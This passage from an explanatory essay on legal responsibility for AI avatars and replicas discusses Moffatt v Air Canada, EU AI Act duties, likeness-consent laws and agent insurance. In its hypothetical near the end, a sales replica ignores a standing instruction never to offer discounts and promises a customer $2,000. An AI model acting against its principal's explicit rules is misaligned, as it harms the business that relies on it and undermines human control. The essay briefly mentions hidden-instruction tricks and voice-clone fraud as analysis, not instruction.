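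The reasoning applies easily to a company whose avatar advises customers, but it is less clear how it would apply to a private person. The tribunal found a duty of care because Air Canada was selling a service to a consumer, and someone whose replica gives a friend bad advice about a flight may have no such duty. A prominent warning that the avatar makes mistakes could also make it less reasonable to rely on its advice.

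### The European Union's AI Act

The disclosure duties in Article 50 of the AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. The *provider*, which develops an AI system or puts its name on it, must design the system so that people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) add that an AI agent should disclose the person for whom it is acting. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Still, naming that person is useful for avatars, because a customer who knows only that they are dealing with an AI does not know whom to complain to.

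A provider need not tell people that they are dealing with AI when this is already obvious, but the Commission would limit this exception to cases where there is almost no doubt. One of its examples is an internal assistant for trained staff who know that they are using AI, so a bot like Allaire's might need no notice. For systems that may talk to children, notices must be easy for a child to understand, and the Commission thinks periodic reminders will probably be necessary. Because these duties concern AI that people might mistake for a human, they would not cover the deception in the Japanese nursery, where humans pretended to be a robot.

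Article 50 requires this notice when an avatar sends a reply by itself, but not when a person properly reviews the same AI-written reply and sends it as their own side of the conversation. The Commission warns companies not to use the mere possibility of human review to get around the rule, and a hurried tap on "Allow" seems unlikely to count as a proper review.

The *deployer*, which uses the system under its own authority, must label deep fakes, meaning realistic AI-generated images, audio or video that could pass as authentic. The Commission's examples include a video of a chief executive's avatar congratulating staff. When employees use the system on their employer's instructions, the employer is the deployer. Purely personal use is exempt, so a parent would not have to label a replica used at home, but its provider would still have to build in the disclosure.

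Stronger duties on human oversight apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used to hire, promote or dismiss people. Providers must ensure that a human can understand such a system's limits, override it and stop it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Most systems on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly. The regulation also moved machinery to a part of the Act where the high-risk duties do not apply directly, so oversight rules for many robot avatars will have to come through machinery law.

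A manager's clone in Europe generally has to identify itself as AI, but the AI Act does not yet require the clone's provider to give anyone a way to overrule it. Complying with the disclosure rules does not make an avatar's conduct lawful, and a fine for breaking them would not compensate the person the avatar misled.

### Consent to being copied

Other rules protect the person whose face or voice a replica copies. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems intended to produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans systems that foreseeably produce such material because their providers did not take reasonable precautions. The ban might apply to some sexual audio in an influencer's cloned voice, but probably not to written chats like many of CarynAI's.

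In the United States, the NO FAKES bill, which members of Congress reintroduced in April 2025, would give people a right to control digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. A licence granted by a living person would have to describe the intended uses and could last no more than ten years. Denmark's government proposed a copyright amendment in 2025 that would give everyone a similar right against realistic imitations of their appearance and voice. Performers also have protection through collective bargaining, since the 2023 agreement between the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Hollywood studios required producers to get consent for digital replicas and to pay for them.

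| Rule | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|
| AI Act: disclosure that an agent is AI | Third parties |
| AI Act: labels on deep fakes | Third parties |
| AI Act: human oversight of high-risk systems | Third parties, such as job applicants |
| AI Act: ban on intimate material without consent | The person copied |
| NO FAKES bill | The person copied |
| Denmark's likeness proposal | The person copied |
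| SAG-AFTRA's 2023 agreement | Performers whom studios copy |

Neither kind of protection can replace the other, because a replica made with full consent can still mislead a customer, and a clearly labelled one may copy somebody who never agreed to it. The likeness rules mainly cover how a person looks and sounds, so they would do little to protect somebody whose former employer trained a text-only chatbot to write and reason like them.

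Mark Fenwick and Paul Jurcys want to fill that gap with what they call data dominion. In Tech Policy Press, they argue that a digital twin is an extension of the person it copies, who should have the final say over its use, transfer and deletion, even if a company built it. (Jurcys co-founded a personal data company, so he has an interest in the idea.) Their proposal would give people far more power over copies of themselves, but if a twin is legally an extension of someone, a court might also expect that person to answer for what it does. Such a law would need to state that ownership alone does not make people liable for copies they never deployed.

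### Insurance

Even when it is clear who should pay, that person may not have the money. Wu and colleagues propose three financial safeguards, which they call agent insurance. A third party could hold the provider's fee until the avatar has verifiably done the work. The provider could put up collateral. Users could buy cover against specified failures, such as the avatar not delivering work, doing it wrongly or acting against the user's intentions. Each policy would have to define the failures it covers, its limits and its exclusions, and claims would depend on records of what the avatar did.

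Insurance could work well for a duplicate payment, where the amount and the mistake are easy to prove. Misread intentions are much harder to insure. An investor whose avatar bought a falling share could claim that it had misunderstood her attitude to risk, and the insurer would have little evidence of what she had wanted beforehand. Written limits would help, because the insurer could check a log to see whether the avatar had broken one.

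Many avatars also depend on the same few models, so their failures may come all at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 avatars, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a $1,000 loss. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, usually between 80 and 120, at an average total cost of $100,000. If the only danger is instead a 1% chance per year that a faulty update makes every avatar cause that loss, the average cost is the same, but the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $10 million in a year when it happens.

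The insurance that Wu and colleagues describe mainly covers users. If an avatar harmed a customer or a child, that person would be covered only if the user or the provider also had liability insurance. Insurance can pay for a child's treatment, but it cannot restore her sight or bring her back to life. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that compensation cannot reverse some harms and that technical controls are still needed to prevent them. Insurance is therefore a reason to supervise an avatar less when it handles invoices, but not a reason to leave it alone with a three-year-old.

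### An unauthorised promise

Suppose a kitchen company uses a replica of one of its saleswomen to answer customers while she is on holiday. A colleague supervises it along with six other avatars. The company has instructed the replica never to offer discounts. A customer considering a $10,000 kitchen mentions that she can buy the same one elsewhere for $9,400, and the replica promises her $2,000 back after delivery. She orders the kitchen, and the company refuses to pay her the $2,000.

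The customer's claim is against the employer, the company that chose to let the replica deal with her. She could not have known about the instruction. If a court treats the promise as the company's own and enforces it, she gets $2,000. If she can show only negligent misrepresentation, as Moffatt did, the court will aim to put her where she would have been without the false statement. She would have bought the other kitchen, so she gets $600. Her claim would be much weaker if the replica had promised her $9,900, which no reasonable customer would believe, or if she had tricked it with a hidden instruction.

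The saleswoman is the *principal* because the replica represents her, but it was working for her employer. She should not owe the customer anything just because the replica copied her. She would deserve some blame if she had encouraged it to be generous, or had seen it offer discounts before and said nothing. If she ran her own business, she would also be the employer and would have to pay. The credit–blame asymmetry could affect her too, since a company that blames her for the discount might still refuse her a commission on the replica's ordinary sales.

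*The operator.* Her colleague's responsibility depends on what he had a chance to do. If the replica asked him to approve the discount and he did so without reading the request, he is partly to blame, and so is the company if it gave him more conversations than anyone could follow. If the software sent no alert, he was in the loop but had no meaningful control over the promise.

*The provider.* The company may be able to recover its loss from the replica's provider. It has a strong case if the provider sold a feature to block discounts and that feature failed. If the ban was only a sentence in the prompt, and the provider had warned that the model might not follow it, the company will probably bear the loss. The contract may also limit what the provider owes. Agent insurance would suit this case because the loss is a definite sum and the replica broke a written rule.

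To work out who is responsible, the company needs records of the conversation, the instructions in force at the time, any alerts and the colleague's response. Without them, it may be unable to pass the cost on to anyone. The customer needs much less evidence. Moffatt, for example, relied mainly on a screenshot to show what the chatbot had said.

The outcome would be different if a fraudster had cloned the saleswoman's voice and made the promise to collect a deposit. Neither she nor the company would have deployed the replica, and the customer might never find the person who did. The customer would have been safer with a way to check the avatar's authority before paying. The European Commission suggests that the EU's digital identity wallets could hold electronic proof of who an agent is and what it may do. A fraudster could copy the saleswoman's voice from a few recordings, but could not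 produce that proof without stealing or forging her company's credentials.
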